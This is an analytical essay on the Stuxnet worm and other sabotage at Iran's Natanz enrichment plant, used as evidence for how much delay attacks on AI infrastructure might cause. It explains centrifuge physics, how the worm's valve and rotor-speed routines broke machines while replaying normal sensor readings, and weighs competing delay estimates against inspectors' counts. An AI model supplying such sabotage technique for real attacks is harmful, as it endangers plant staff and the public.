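# Stuxnet and the attacks on Natanz as evidence of how much delay sabotage can impose

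## Uranium enrichment at Natanz and how a setback is measured

Natanz, in central Iran, houses the country's largest uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the one uranium isotope that can readily fuel a reactor or a bomb. The plant began work in 2007, and over the next fourteen years saboteurs struck the site with a computer worm, an explosion and a power cut. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed it openly. Officials and analysts have put the delay from these attacks at anything from weeks to years, and much of that spread comes from measuring different things. A government could also try to slow a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI) by damaging the chips, buildings, power supply and networks that AI models need. Natanz is useful evidence about such sabotage because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted the equipment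 there before and after several attacks.

### What a centrifuge does

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. According to Oelrich and Barzashka's *How a Centrifuge Works*, a typical power reactor needs uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a weapon needs 80 to 95 percent. The two isotopes are chemically alike, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It uses uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas at moderate temperatures. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium.

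A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas inside a thin tube, the rotor, at speeds that can exceed 60,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate slightly near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation carries the wall gas toward one end and the axis gas toward the other, where a pipe draws off the slightly enriched gas.

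A single centrifuge processes very little gas and enriches it only slightly. Engineers therefore run many centrifuges in parallel as a stage, to process more gas, and connect the stages into a cascade. Each stage passes its enriched gas to the next and sends its depleted gas back for another pass. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study of the Stuxnet worm by a German control-systems specialist, Iran's cascades until 2012 had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at stage 10. Later cascades hold up to 174. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel, with only the piping between them changed.

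Those early cascades used the IR-1, Iran's copy of a Pakistani centrifuge based on a European design of the 1960s and 1970s. Specialists rate centrifuges in separative work units (SWU) per year, a measure of the effort needed to raise the concentration of uranium-235. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, estimated the Pakistani original at 2 to 3 SWU a year. Iran Watch, a research project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, puts the IR-1's actual average at Natanz at about 0.8. For the more advanced centrifuges that followed, it assumes 4 SWU for the IR-2m and IR-4 and 6.6 for the IR-6, or five to eight times the output of an IR-1. Comparing centrifuge counts from 2010 and 2025 therefore requires converting them into output.

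### Why a change of speed or pressure can wreck one

A centrifuge is more productive the faster it spins. In the theoretical limit that Glaser cites, separating power rises with the fourth power of the rotor wall's speed, although in very fast machines it rises only with the square. Designers therefore have a strong reason to run rotors close to the highest speed the material can bear. For the IR-1's aluminium rotor, that limit is a wall speed of about 350 metres a second, and the rotor already runs at roughly that speed at its normal 63,000 revolutions a minute. The load on the wall grows with the square of the speed, so a rotor turning 10 percent too fast carries about 21 percent more load.

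Slowing a centrifuge down can also damage it. The IR-1 runs above certain critical speeds at which the rotor resonates and shakes. It has to pass through them as it speeds up and again as it slows down, and Langner notes that it can break on any pass. A power failure can therefore do some of the same harm as a malicious command. Iran Watch lists sudden loss of power among the things that can destroy a running centrifuge, and considers machines that were installed but not running to be less exposed.

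The gas inside a centrifuge is normally kept close to a vacuum. A slight rise in pressure upsets the separation, and a larger one packs more gas into the rotor and strains it. Past a certain pressure, the gas turns solid. The Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), a Washington research body led by David Albright, gives figures for the IR-1 centrifuge in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It estimates that the normal pressure at the rotor wall is 20 to 30 torr, against about 760 for the open atmosphere, and that the gas solidifies at about 130, so roughly a fivefold rise would be enough. Solid uranium hexafluoride that builds up unevenly unbalances the rotor, which then wobbles until it ruins its bearings or hits the casing.

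When a centrifuge crashes, it can also wreck others, because the spinning rotor's energy turns mostly into heat and drives a pulse of hot gas into the pipes they share. Each centrifuge at Natanz therefore has a vibration sensor and three valves designed to cut it off within milliseconds, so that the cascade can keep running while technicians replace the broken machine. Iran needed this system because its IR-1s broke often. In *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, written in early 2011, Albright and Stricker put the failure rate at about 10 percent a year. In a plant of 4,500 machines, that is about 450 breakages a year without sabotage, and anyone estimating how many centrifuges an attack destroyed has to subtract these from the total.

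### The site and the attacks on it

Three parts of Natanz matter for the later cases. The largest is the Fuel Enrichment Plant, which enriches uranium in bulk in underground halls. The second is the smaller Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, originally above ground, where Iran tests new centrifuge models and, by 2025, also enriched some uranium to 60 percent. The third was an above-ground workshop where technicians assembled centrifuges before installing them. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran installs advanced centrifuges at underground Natanz plant, IAEA says* reports that after the workshop burned down, Iran told the IAEA it would move three cascades of advanced centrifuges from the pilot plant to the underground one.

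The effect of damage at Natanz depends on which part is hit. Damage to the underground halls cuts current production, while damage to the pilot plant mainly delays new centrifuge models. Losing the assembly workshop does not stop centrifuges that are already running, but new ones arrive late or not at all.

The attacks, in order:

- 2007 to 2010: the Stuxnet worm, in at least two versions. Langner dates the first known sample to 2007 and a change of method to 2009; a Belarusian anti-virus company came across the worm in 2010.
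- July 2020: an explosion and fire in the centrifuge assembly building.
- April 2021: a blackout in the underground enrichment halls.
- 13 to 24 June 2025: Israeli attacks on several nuclear facilities, with American attacks on three of them on 22 June, as dated in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).
- From 28 February 2026: a second war, with further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

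### What the inspectors count

The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran include three kinds of figures that bear on sabotage: centrifuges installed, centrifuges being fed with gas, and uranium produced. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) gives the last full count before the 2025 bombing. In late May 2025, the underground plant had 101 cascades installed, of which 82 were operating, meaning that they had received gas and someone was collecting the product. Iran estimated that the plant had made 2,671 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5 percent between 8 February and 16 May. The gap between installed and operating machines had been wider in late 2010, when only about 60 percent of those installed were enriching, Albright and Stricker wrote.

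The IAEA's count of enriching centrifuges may include broken machines, because an operating cascade can contain them. The Institute thought some centrifuges that crashed in 2008 and 2009 might have stayed in the count until workers removed them, but it had too little data to be sure. Dividing production by the number of machines counted as enriching helps reveal such cases. If output per machine drops while the count stays level, some machines are probably broken or running badly. Inspectors also record what has changed but seldom why. Langner, who reconstructed the worm's attack code in detail, still allows that the trouble visible in the 2009 reports could in theory have had a cause other than the worm.

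The record has also become less complete over time. On 23 February 2021, weeks before the blackout, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors could still count centrifuges in the halls, but they could no longer track the manufacture of rotors and other parts, and the IAEA says it cannot restore that knowledge. It also had to rely on Iranian estimates for uranium still inside the process. The missing manufacturing data matter because how fast a plant recovers depends on its supply of spare machines. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran had built just 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have had more than 1,300 in storage.

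Inspectors have made no counts since June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November 2026 that Iran had still not let them into the facilities bombed that June. They have also never entered another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. The agency is increasingly worried about that plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Claims about Stuxnet and the 2020 explosion can therefore be checked against a fairly good record of machines and production, claims about the blackout against a poorer one, and claims about the bombing against satellite pictures and inference.

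### Four ways to measure a setback

An outage is the time after an attack when equipment is stopped or runs at reduced output. Recovery time runs from the attack until output or capacity returns to its earlier level. Net delay is how much later the programme reaches a given total or capability than it would have without the attack. The fourth measure is the change in breakout time. Breakout time is the estimated time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, excluding the time needed to build the bomb itself.

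An invented plant shows how far these can differ. It has 4,500 machines enriching, and an attack puts 1,000 of them out of action for six months, after which all of them return. The outage and the recovery time are both six months. The lost output is much smaller, because 3,500 machines kept working:

6 months × 1,000 / 4,500 ≈ 1.3 months of production

If the plant would otherwise have stayed the same size, every production target that falls after the repair slips by 1.3 months, which is the net delay. Headlines of "six months" and "about six weeks" could both describe this attack correctly.

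Outage and recovery time can also differ. If the operators install 1,000 new machines in an empty hall within two months, output has recovered, even though the wrecked cascades may stand idle for a year.

Breakout time depends on how much separative work remains and how fast the plant can do it:

breakout time = work still needed / (number of machines × yearly output per machine)

By Iran Watch's figures, making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 3,900 units of work starting from natural uranium, about 1,200 from uranium enriched to 5 percent, and only about 110 from 60 percent. Most of the work is therefore in reaching 5 percent. If the invented plant runs IR-1s at 0.8 units a year each and already holds enough 5 percent material for a bomb, its breakout time is 4.0 months before the attack, 5.1 months with 1,000 machines missing, and 4.0 months again once they return.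 But if Iran builds up enough 60 percent material for a bomb during the repairs, the damaged plant, with 3,500 machines, would need about two weeks. By this measure, the programme would be far closer to a bomb than before the attack, despite having lost more than a fifth of its machines.

These are idealised minimums. They leave out, among other things, the time needed to rearrange the piping and start up, and published estimates for the real plant have been longer. Albright and Stricker reported an American estimate of about one year for Natanz in early 2011, when some 5,000 IR-1s were enriching there. They also reported the Institute's estimate of six months if Iran prepared in advance and ran the machines somewhat better. These two informed estimates for the same plant differed by six months even without accounting for sabotage.

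### The plant that nobody attacked

Net delay is the measure policymakers usually care about, but it is the only one of the four that even perfect inspections could not reveal. Estimating it requires a judgment about what Iran would have done if nobody had attacked, and most estimates differ on this point.

The delay of 1.3 months calculated above applies to a plant of constant size. Suppose instead that the plant was growing and that its workshop could supply 1,000 centrifuges every six months. Without the attack, it would have had 5,500 machines after six months. With the attack, it has 4,500, because the new machines only replace those it lost. Recovery time is still six months, but the plant is now six months behind where it would have been, and it keeps losing output until the workshop speeds up or the halls fill. If the plant already had 1,000 good machines installed and idle, the operators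 could switch gas to them, and the net delay might be days or weeks.

Even at the time, it was hard to know which of these was closest to Iran's position. Albright and Stricker thought that shortages of imported material limited Iran to 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all, with about 9,000 in place and 2,000 already broken. If so, each wrecked machine was close to a permanent loss. They also reported that Iran had raised its monthly production and increased the number of machines enriching uranium from 4,000 to 5,000, yet output was "significantly lower than expected by now". Both can be true, because the size of the setback depends entirely on how much output one expected.

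By 2010, forecasts of when Iran could have a bomb had a poor record. *Chief obstacle to Iran's nuclear effort*, by two analysts at the Arms Control Association, argued in the Christian Science Monitor that December that bad centrifuges had been holding the programme back since long before the worm. Iran could run only about half of its 8,500 installed machines, and those at about 60 percent of capacity. The analysts recalled that in 1995 the United States had thought Iran could have a bomb by 2003, and that Benjamin Netanyahu had written in the same year of three to five years. In April 2010 an American general again gave Congress an estimate of three to five years. Measuring Stuxnet's effect against forecasts like these would attribute to the worm years of delay that the IR-1 centrifuge had already caused.

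## How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges and how many were lost

Because the IR-1 broke so often by itself, any estimate of Stuxnet's damage has to start with what the worm could do to a centrifuge. Ralph Langner and engineers at Symantec, an American antivirus company, studied the code and found two attack routines. The first closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The second, which replaced it in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Both worked through industrial controllers, the small computers that run a plant's valves and motors, and were built to leave normal readings on the operators' screens. The analysts largely agree about the code, but the number of centrifuges it broke is much less certain. The usual figure of about 1,000 comes from counts of centrifuges that Iran removed, and the inspectors' reports do not give the cause of failure.

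### Closing valves to raise the pressure

*Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dated the first known version to November 2007 at the latest and its development to November 2005 or earlier. This version exploited the plant's safety system, the valves that cut a failing centrifuge off from its cascade. If the valves cut off several centrifuges in one stage at once, the gas has fewer centrifuges to flow through and the pressure rises. Iran's engineers had therefore given every stage an exhaust valve that vents excess gas into a dump system. Langner regards this arrangement as Iran's own workaround, which Pakistan probably never needed because its centrifuges were more reliable.

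The attack code first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so screens and alarms showed a plant running normally. Langner (2011) reports this finding and notes that Symantec later confirmed it. The code then shut the valves on 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges, including all those in the first two and last two stages, where gas leaves the cascade. Fresh gas kept flowing into the feed stage, which stayed open. Langner believes, with some doubt, that the code also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the exhaust valves never opened. The run ended after a set time or when certain conditions were met, such as a fivefold rise in pressure near the feed stage. The code then opened another set of valves, probably to empty the cascade.

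The Institute calculated that gas solidifying after a fivefold rise in pressure could destroy up to 54 centrifuges in a cascade, or 30 if those in the feed stage survived. One controller ran six cascades, so a single run of the attack could in theory destroy between 180 and 324 centrifuges. Trapped gas heating up might also damage the 110 closed-off centrifuges in each cascade, but the Institute thought this effect was not well understood.

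It is unclear whether this version broke any centrifuges. The Institute found that up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase of operation, which is close to the share of a cascade that 30 machines make up, 18 percent. It also found that output per machine fell in late 2008 and early 2009 while the number of machines counted as enriching stayed level. But it acknowledged that incompetent operation could explain the 20 percent. The match between the two percentages is also weaker than it looks, because the code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, the next larger unit of the plant. One run that spared the feed stages would therefore have broken at most about 6 percent of the module's machines, and reaching 20 percent would have taken several damaging runs.

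### Changing the speed of the rotors

Each IR-1 centrifuge has its own motor, and a frequency converter sets the motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. The 2009 version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that command these converters. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the sequence, drawing on Symantec's work. The code commanded the motors to speed up from their normal 1,064 hertz (cycles per second) towards 1,410 for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow towards 2 hertz and then speed back up, with the slowdown lasting 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle started again.

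At 1,410 hertz the rotor wall moves at 443 metres a second. Albright and colleagues put the breaking speed of the aluminium tube at 440 to 450, well above the limit of about 350 that Glaser gives, presumably because a working limit leaves a margin for safety. The rotors probably never got that far. Albright and colleagues worked out that the converters could add only about 317 hertz in 15 minutes at the rate the code ordered:

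0.3525 hertz per second × 900 seconds ≈ 317 hertz

An increase of 317 hertz would take a centrifuge from its normal 1,064 hertz to 1,381, or from 1,007 hertz to 1,324. Iran often ran its machines at the lower starting speed to reduce the strain on them. After the increase, the rotor walls would have carried roughly 55 to 70 percent more load than at 1,064 hertz. The rotors might also have reached a resonance above their normal operating range, which would break them.

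Analysts disagree about how much the centrifuges slowed. Langner describes them as coming almost to a stop, which would take them twice through the speeds at which they shake. Albright and colleagues thought they might lose less than 200 hertz before the attack ended. Other safety equipment could also have limited the damage. Symantec told the Institute it had found nothing in this version of Stuxnet to stop the plant from dumping gas out of a cascade in trouble.

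The speed attack hid itself more simply than the valve attack. Langner found that only the valve attack replayed recorded readings, although many accounts say the speed attack did. The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that read them would have gone on showing the last normal figure. Rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. The code also switched off the converters' own warnings. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the change in the cascade hall if they had taken off their ear protection.

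### Slow wear or quick destruction

Langner thinks the attackers meant Stuxnet to destroy only a few centrifuges at a time, though many commentators have criticized it for destroying so few. The valve code monitored the centrifuges closely and could stop the attack before the gas solidified, even though continuing would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once. The speed attack left the cascade protection system working, even though the attackers already had code that could disable it. A mass failure would have sent Iranian engineers looking for a single cause, and Langner thinks they would have found it fairly easily. Rotors that cracked early from accumulated stress would have looked like the same centrifuge trouble Iran had always had.

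Langner also argues that destroying all of the roughly 4,000 centrifuges Iran was operating in the summer of 2010 would not have ended the programme, because Iran had another 5,000 ready to use. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Langner thinks the attackers gained more by leaving engineers unable to understand why their plant kept failing than by destroying machines.

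Langner's argument is convincing for the valve attack, where the code itself contains the stopping conditions, but less so for the speed attack. The Institute inferred from the change of method that the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack could, and it believed that the speed attack broke most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit. Langner calls the later version cruder and easier to detect. He suggests that different people with different priorities had taken over the operation, but that is speculation. The timetable of the speed attack does support him. Albright and colleagues pointed out that if the first burst of speed was meant to destroy everything, the slowdown a month later would have had little left to break. The argument about reserves also depends on Iran being able to replace the centrifuges it lost, which the Institute doubted because Iran was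 short of materials.

If Langner is right, some of the centrifuges Stuxnet damaged failed one at a time between attacks. These failures would be very hard to tell from ordinary breakages, and an estimate based on sudden mass removals would leave them out.

### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Albright and colleagues arrived at about 1,000 centrifuges by comparing successive IAEA reports on module A26, the second that Iran installed in the underground plant. It held 18 cascades, or 2,952 IR-1s. The cascades changed as follows:

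| IAEA data for module A26 | Enriching | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 (by subtraction) | 11 |

Iran was still adding machines elsewhere, and the plant's total peaked at 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. The 11 cascades disconnected by February contained 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines, the equivalent of six cascades. They inferred that these machines had broken.

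That inference could be wrong in either direction. Operators clearing a damaged cascade may also have removed sound machines. They may also have quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that kept enriching, and those losses would not appear in the quarterly figures. A Washington Post report, *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011), supports the view that many of the machines were broken. According to Warrick, the inspectors' surveillance cameras recorded workers hauling away "crate after crate of broken equipment" between late 2009 and the spring of 2010.

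The Institute was more definite in its second report, in February 2011. Iran Times quotes it as blaming Stuxnet for about 1,000 of Iran's 2,000 lost centrifuges and routine operation for the rest. The Institute thought Iran had probably prevented further losses by shutting down many cascades for months. It called the damage relatively limited and concluded that destroying centrifuges by cyber attack may be harder than people assumed.

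Two features of Stuxnet's code connect it to Natanz. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* describes valve code written for six groups of 164 devices. Each group is the size of a Natanz cascade, and a module's 18 cascades divide into three sets of six. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) also compared the code's data with how the plant grouped centrifuges into stages. In *Another Piece of the Stuxnet Puzzle*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considered the link to the centrifuge structure at Natanz conclusive.

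This match is strong evidence of the attackers' target, but it provides little information about the losses of 2009 and 2010. Module A24 also had cascades of 164 centrifuges and showed no obvious damage, so the match does not single out A26. The match also comes from the valve code, which the attackers had disabled in the version that circulated from 2009.

The other link is the speed to which the later code returned the motors, 1,064 hertz. In mid-2008, before anyone had publicly identified the worm, an unnamed government official had given the Institute exactly that figure as the IR-1's nominal frequency. Another unnamed official, close to the IAEA, put it at 1,065. This part of the case is incomplete, because the code attacked only if it found enough converters from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish, and the Institute could not confirm that the underground plant used either.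 Iran had also bought converters from German and Turkish companies. A hall equipped with those would not have triggered the attack, which might explain why A24 escaped.

Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago" but that staff had stopped it from doing harm. Days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" through software installed in electronic parts. Salehi's date, around the middle of 2009, fits the decline in A26. Ahmadinejad had strong reason to play down the damage, so his admission is good evidence that sabotage affected some machines. But he gave no number and did not name Stuxnet, and his wording could also describe equipment that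 had been tampered with. The Institute had heard reports that a foreign intelligence service had earlier sabotaged Turkish converters at the pilot plant.

### Worm damage or ordinary breakage

The loss of 1,000 centrifuges can be roughly compared with the ordinary failure rate of about 10 percent a year, a figure from unnamed officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, a module of 2,952 centrifuges would lose about 74 in a quarter. If most of the 1,000 came from A26 and failed in the quarter before the February 2010 report, they broke at more than ten times the usual rate. The excess is much smaller if the losses were spread over the whole plant and the half year that Warrick describes. A plant of 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 435 in six months without any sabotage, and 1,000 is a little over twice that.

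Ordinary failures can also come in clusters. Albright and colleagues considered whether many machines in A26 were badly made or assembled and eventually failed together. They thought it unusual, though not impossible, for a second module to be worse than the first, and they could not see why such machines would have lasted so long before failing. They also considered whether A26 was the first module built mainly from Iranian parts. That would require Pakistani suppliers to have provided far more centrifuges for A24 than either country admitted, and Albright and colleagues found no evidence of this. These objections are reasonable and make a manufacturing fault less likely, but they don't rule it out.

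Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, was more sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she accepted that the worm may have been capable of serious damage but called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive", and judged the 2009 version not very effective. Her description of the evidence is fair, but later writers have often left out the doubt. Van Dine (2017), for example, writes that it eventually became clear that the breakages at Natanz were not standard mechanical failures, although the inspectors' figures cannot show this.

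A dated log of breakages for each cascade would do much to separate Stuxnet's damage from ordinary failures. Damage from the worm should come in bursts about 27 days apart, with many machines in a cascade failing within the same hour, while ordinary failures should be more scattered. The IAEA's quarterly reports came out too rarely to show such a pattern, and the camera footage would show when a machine was removed, not when it failed. Other useful evidence would be the contents of the plant's controllers, a list of which cascades used the targeted converters, and an examination of the broken rotors.

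Iran holds most of this evidence, and none of it appears in the published analyses. Langner wrote in 2013 that no information was available on how many controllers the worm had infected. Iran never let the IAEA examine the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers, and it did not declare which converters it used. The worm probably caused much of the breakage in A26, given the timing, the match in speed and Ahmadinejad's admission. But the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many machines Iran replaced, and analysts inferred the cause afterwards.

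### What the operation needed

Development had started by November 2005, about four years before the losses in A26 appeared. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the code on a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed than full ones do. He infers this from the complexity of the code, not from a witness. If he is right, the attackers needed their own copy of part of a secret enrichment plant, which he concludes only a state could have built.

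They also needed detailed information. The valve code used the plant's own numbering for some pressure sensors, and the speed code depended on equipment that even the IAEA could not identify. The Institute concluded in February 2011 that only an insider could have supplied so much detail. The information could also go out of date. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the valve attack useless.

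The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry the worm in. The first version spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, so it had to reach one of their computers directly or on a USB stick. The later version used previously unknown flaws in Windows to copy itself across local networks and through USB sticks. It also carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost their direct route to the right computers and instead infected the laptops of outside contractors, who unknowingly carried the worm into the plant. Albright and colleagues thought that the plant's own staff might have done the same.

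Farwell and Rohozinski were less impressed. In *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (2011), they called the worm a "Frankenstein patchwork" of existing code and techniques from the criminal world, and argued that borrowing these saved money and helped hide who was responsible. Their criticism mostly concerns how the worm spread and communicated, so it does not rebut Langner's point about testing, which concerns the part that damaged centrifuges.

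Much of what is publicly known about who ran the operation also comes from unnamed officials. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had developed and used the worm. Langner estimated that perhaps five to ten senior officials were willing to talk to Sanger, and thought they were eager to take credit. Because they had an interest in making the operation look successful, their accounts are not enough to establish how many centrifuges it destroyed.

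The attackers had limited control over the worm once they released it. The later version spread through contractors' other clients to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, and Langner found nothing in the code that could remove it from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications company blocked the servers the attackers used to monitor and update the worm. After that, the copies already inside the plant could only keep running as programmed. Iranian engineers could find an infected programming computer by searching for a single file name.

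## How far Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran range from no time at all to five years or more. The longer estimates are mostly of the delay to a bomb, and some include the effects of sanctions and unreliable centrifuges. The shorter ones are based on uranium production at Natanz, which the IAEA tracked. Monthly output there rose by about two fifths in the winter of 2009 to 2010, while workers were removing broken machines. Even so, the IAEA's figures suggest that Iran lost about three months of production and perhaps half a year of expansion. To reach a delay of two years, one has to attribute to Stuxnet problems that also had other causes.

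### The estimates

Two of the most quoted statements about the delay concerned Iran's nuclear programme in general, not Stuxnet specifically. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the retiring head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, said that Iran might not have a nuclear weapon before 2015, and cited technical difficulties. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, said the same month that the programme had slowed, and gave most of the credit to sanctions. Newspapers summed up both remarks as a setback of several years. Dagan's view was disputed in Israel, where the new head of military intelligence said, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that sanctions had not held the programme up and that Iran could produce bombs within two years.

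Computer security specialists did credit the worm. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* reports that Langner thought in December 2010 that it might have set the nuclear programme back by two years. By 2013 Langner was more cautious and called the outcome at Natanz unclear. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*

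In June 2012 the New York Times published an American estimate that sabotage had delayed Iran's enrichment by a year and a half to two years, in a graphic titled *How a Secret Cyberwar Program Worked*. The estimate covered the whole sabotage campaign from 2007 onwards, code-named Olympic Games, of which Stuxnet was part. The newspaper didn't explain how the estimate was made, and added that others thought it too high.

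Analysts who worked from the IAEA's figures found much less delay. The Institute concluded in February 2011 that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow the plant's growth, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*). Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, denied any slowdown. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, allowed for at most a temporary slowdown, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation.

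| Speaker | Date | Delay | What was late | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langner, to The Jerusalem Post | December 2010 | Possibly two years | Nuclear programme | Study of the worm's code |
| Meir Dagan | January 2011 | No bomb before 2015 | A nuclear weapon | Technical difficulties; worm not named |
| Hillary Clinton | January 2011 | Several years | Nuclear programme | Mainly sanctions; worm not named |
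| The Institute | February 2011 | No figure | Growth of the plant, but not of the uranium stock | IAEA counts |
| Jones | March 2011 | None | Production of low-enriched uranium | IAEA production figures |
| US government, in *How a Secret Cyberwar Program Worked* | June 2012 | 1.5 to 2 years | Progress towards a weapons capability | Unpublished |
| Kaspersky Lab | By 2013 | Five years or more | Progress towards a weapon | None given |
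| Jon Lindsay | 2013 | Temporary slowdown at best | Rate of enrichment | Published evidence |
| Barzashka | 2013 | None, perhaps a gain | Enrichment and weapons potential | IAEA inventories |

### What the inspectors recorded

The figures below for 2008 to August 2010 come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009, 2010) and the updates of May and September 2010. The November 2010 figures come from *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010), and the February 2011 figures come from Jones. Both sources took their figures from later IAEA reports. The cascade figures for November 2011 come from the IAEA (2011), and the 2013 total comes from the Cato Institute. Weights are for uranium hexafluoride enriched to about 3.5 percent.

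| Date | Machines installed | Machines enriching | Total produced since 2007 (kg) | Output since previous entry (kg a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | – | – | 839 | – |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 | 81 |
| January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 | 115 |
| May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | 2,427 | 120 |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 2,803 | 118 |
| Early November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 | 134 |
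| February 2011 | about 8,000 | 5,184 | 3,606 | 133 |
| November 2011 | 54 cascades | 37 cascades | – | – |
| 2013 | – | – | 8,271 | – |

The machine counts and production totals date from slightly different days. The production rate for January 2010 is measured from an inventory on 22 November 2009, in which the IAEA verified a total of 1,808 kilograms.

These totals are for production. The stock on hand was somewhat smaller, because by mid-February 2011 Iran had used about a tenth of its low-enriched uranium to make uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. The Cato Institute calls the 2013 figure of 8,271 kilograms a stockpile, but it is probably a production total too, since the institute compares it with the 2008 production total of 839 kilograms. Even if the 2013 figure dates from the end of that year, Iran had produced an average of about 134 kilograms a month since February 2011.

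Each production figure is partly Iran's own estimate, because some of the product is still inside the plant on the day of the count. In August 2010 Iran told the IAEA that it had underestimated this amount. The increase in production doesn't depend on these estimates, because it also appears in the weight of the cylinders Iran had already filled, which inspectors could check. The cylinders held 814 kilograms of product for November 2008 to October 2009, or about 71 a month, and 581 kilograms for late November 2009 to 1 May 2010, or about 110 a month.

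### How output rose while machines were breaking

Most of the centrifuges that Iran removed that winter had already stopped producing. The 11 cascades in module A26 that inspectors found disconnected at the end of January were almost certainly among the 12 that had no gas in them in November. Taking them apart therefore reduced current output only slightly, and the number of machines enriching uranium across the plant fell from 3,936 to 3,772.

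The centrifuges that remained produced more. Their output rose from 81 to 115 kilograms a month because Iran fed in more gas and needed less of it for each kilogram of product. Iran fed in about 910 kilograms of gas a month in the year to October 2009, and about 1,130 a month between late November and the end of January. The gas needed for each kilogram of product fell from 11.2 kilograms to 9.8, but by spring it had risen to 10.8. Albright and colleagues also noticed this decline in efficiency and thought the centrifuges might have been enriching poorly, but could not tell whether the worm was responsible.

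Output per machine was very low in 2009. The counts for June, August and November of that year average about 4,500 enriching machines, which gives 0.018 kilograms per machine a month. In the first eight months of 2010, it rose to between 0.030 and 0.031 kilograms. Replacing broken machines that were still in the count would explain some of the improvement, but the figures also fit the operators having shut down their worst cascades or become better at their jobs.

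Albright, Stricker and Walrond found that output per machine fell by about 10 percent in the autumn of 2010, but warned that their figure was hard to interpret. They had divided the quarter's production by the 4,816 machines enriching at the end of the quarter, although about 1,000 of these had started during it. Dividing by the average of the machine counts at the start and end of the quarter gives an output per machine of 0.031, the same as before.

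### Recovery time and lost output

Total output shows no drop. It came closest to one between 30 October and 22 November 2009, when the recorded total rose by only 45 kilograms, or about 60 kilograms a month. But this figure comes from comparing an Iranian estimate with a verified inventory, and an error of a few percent in the estimate would explain the slower rise.

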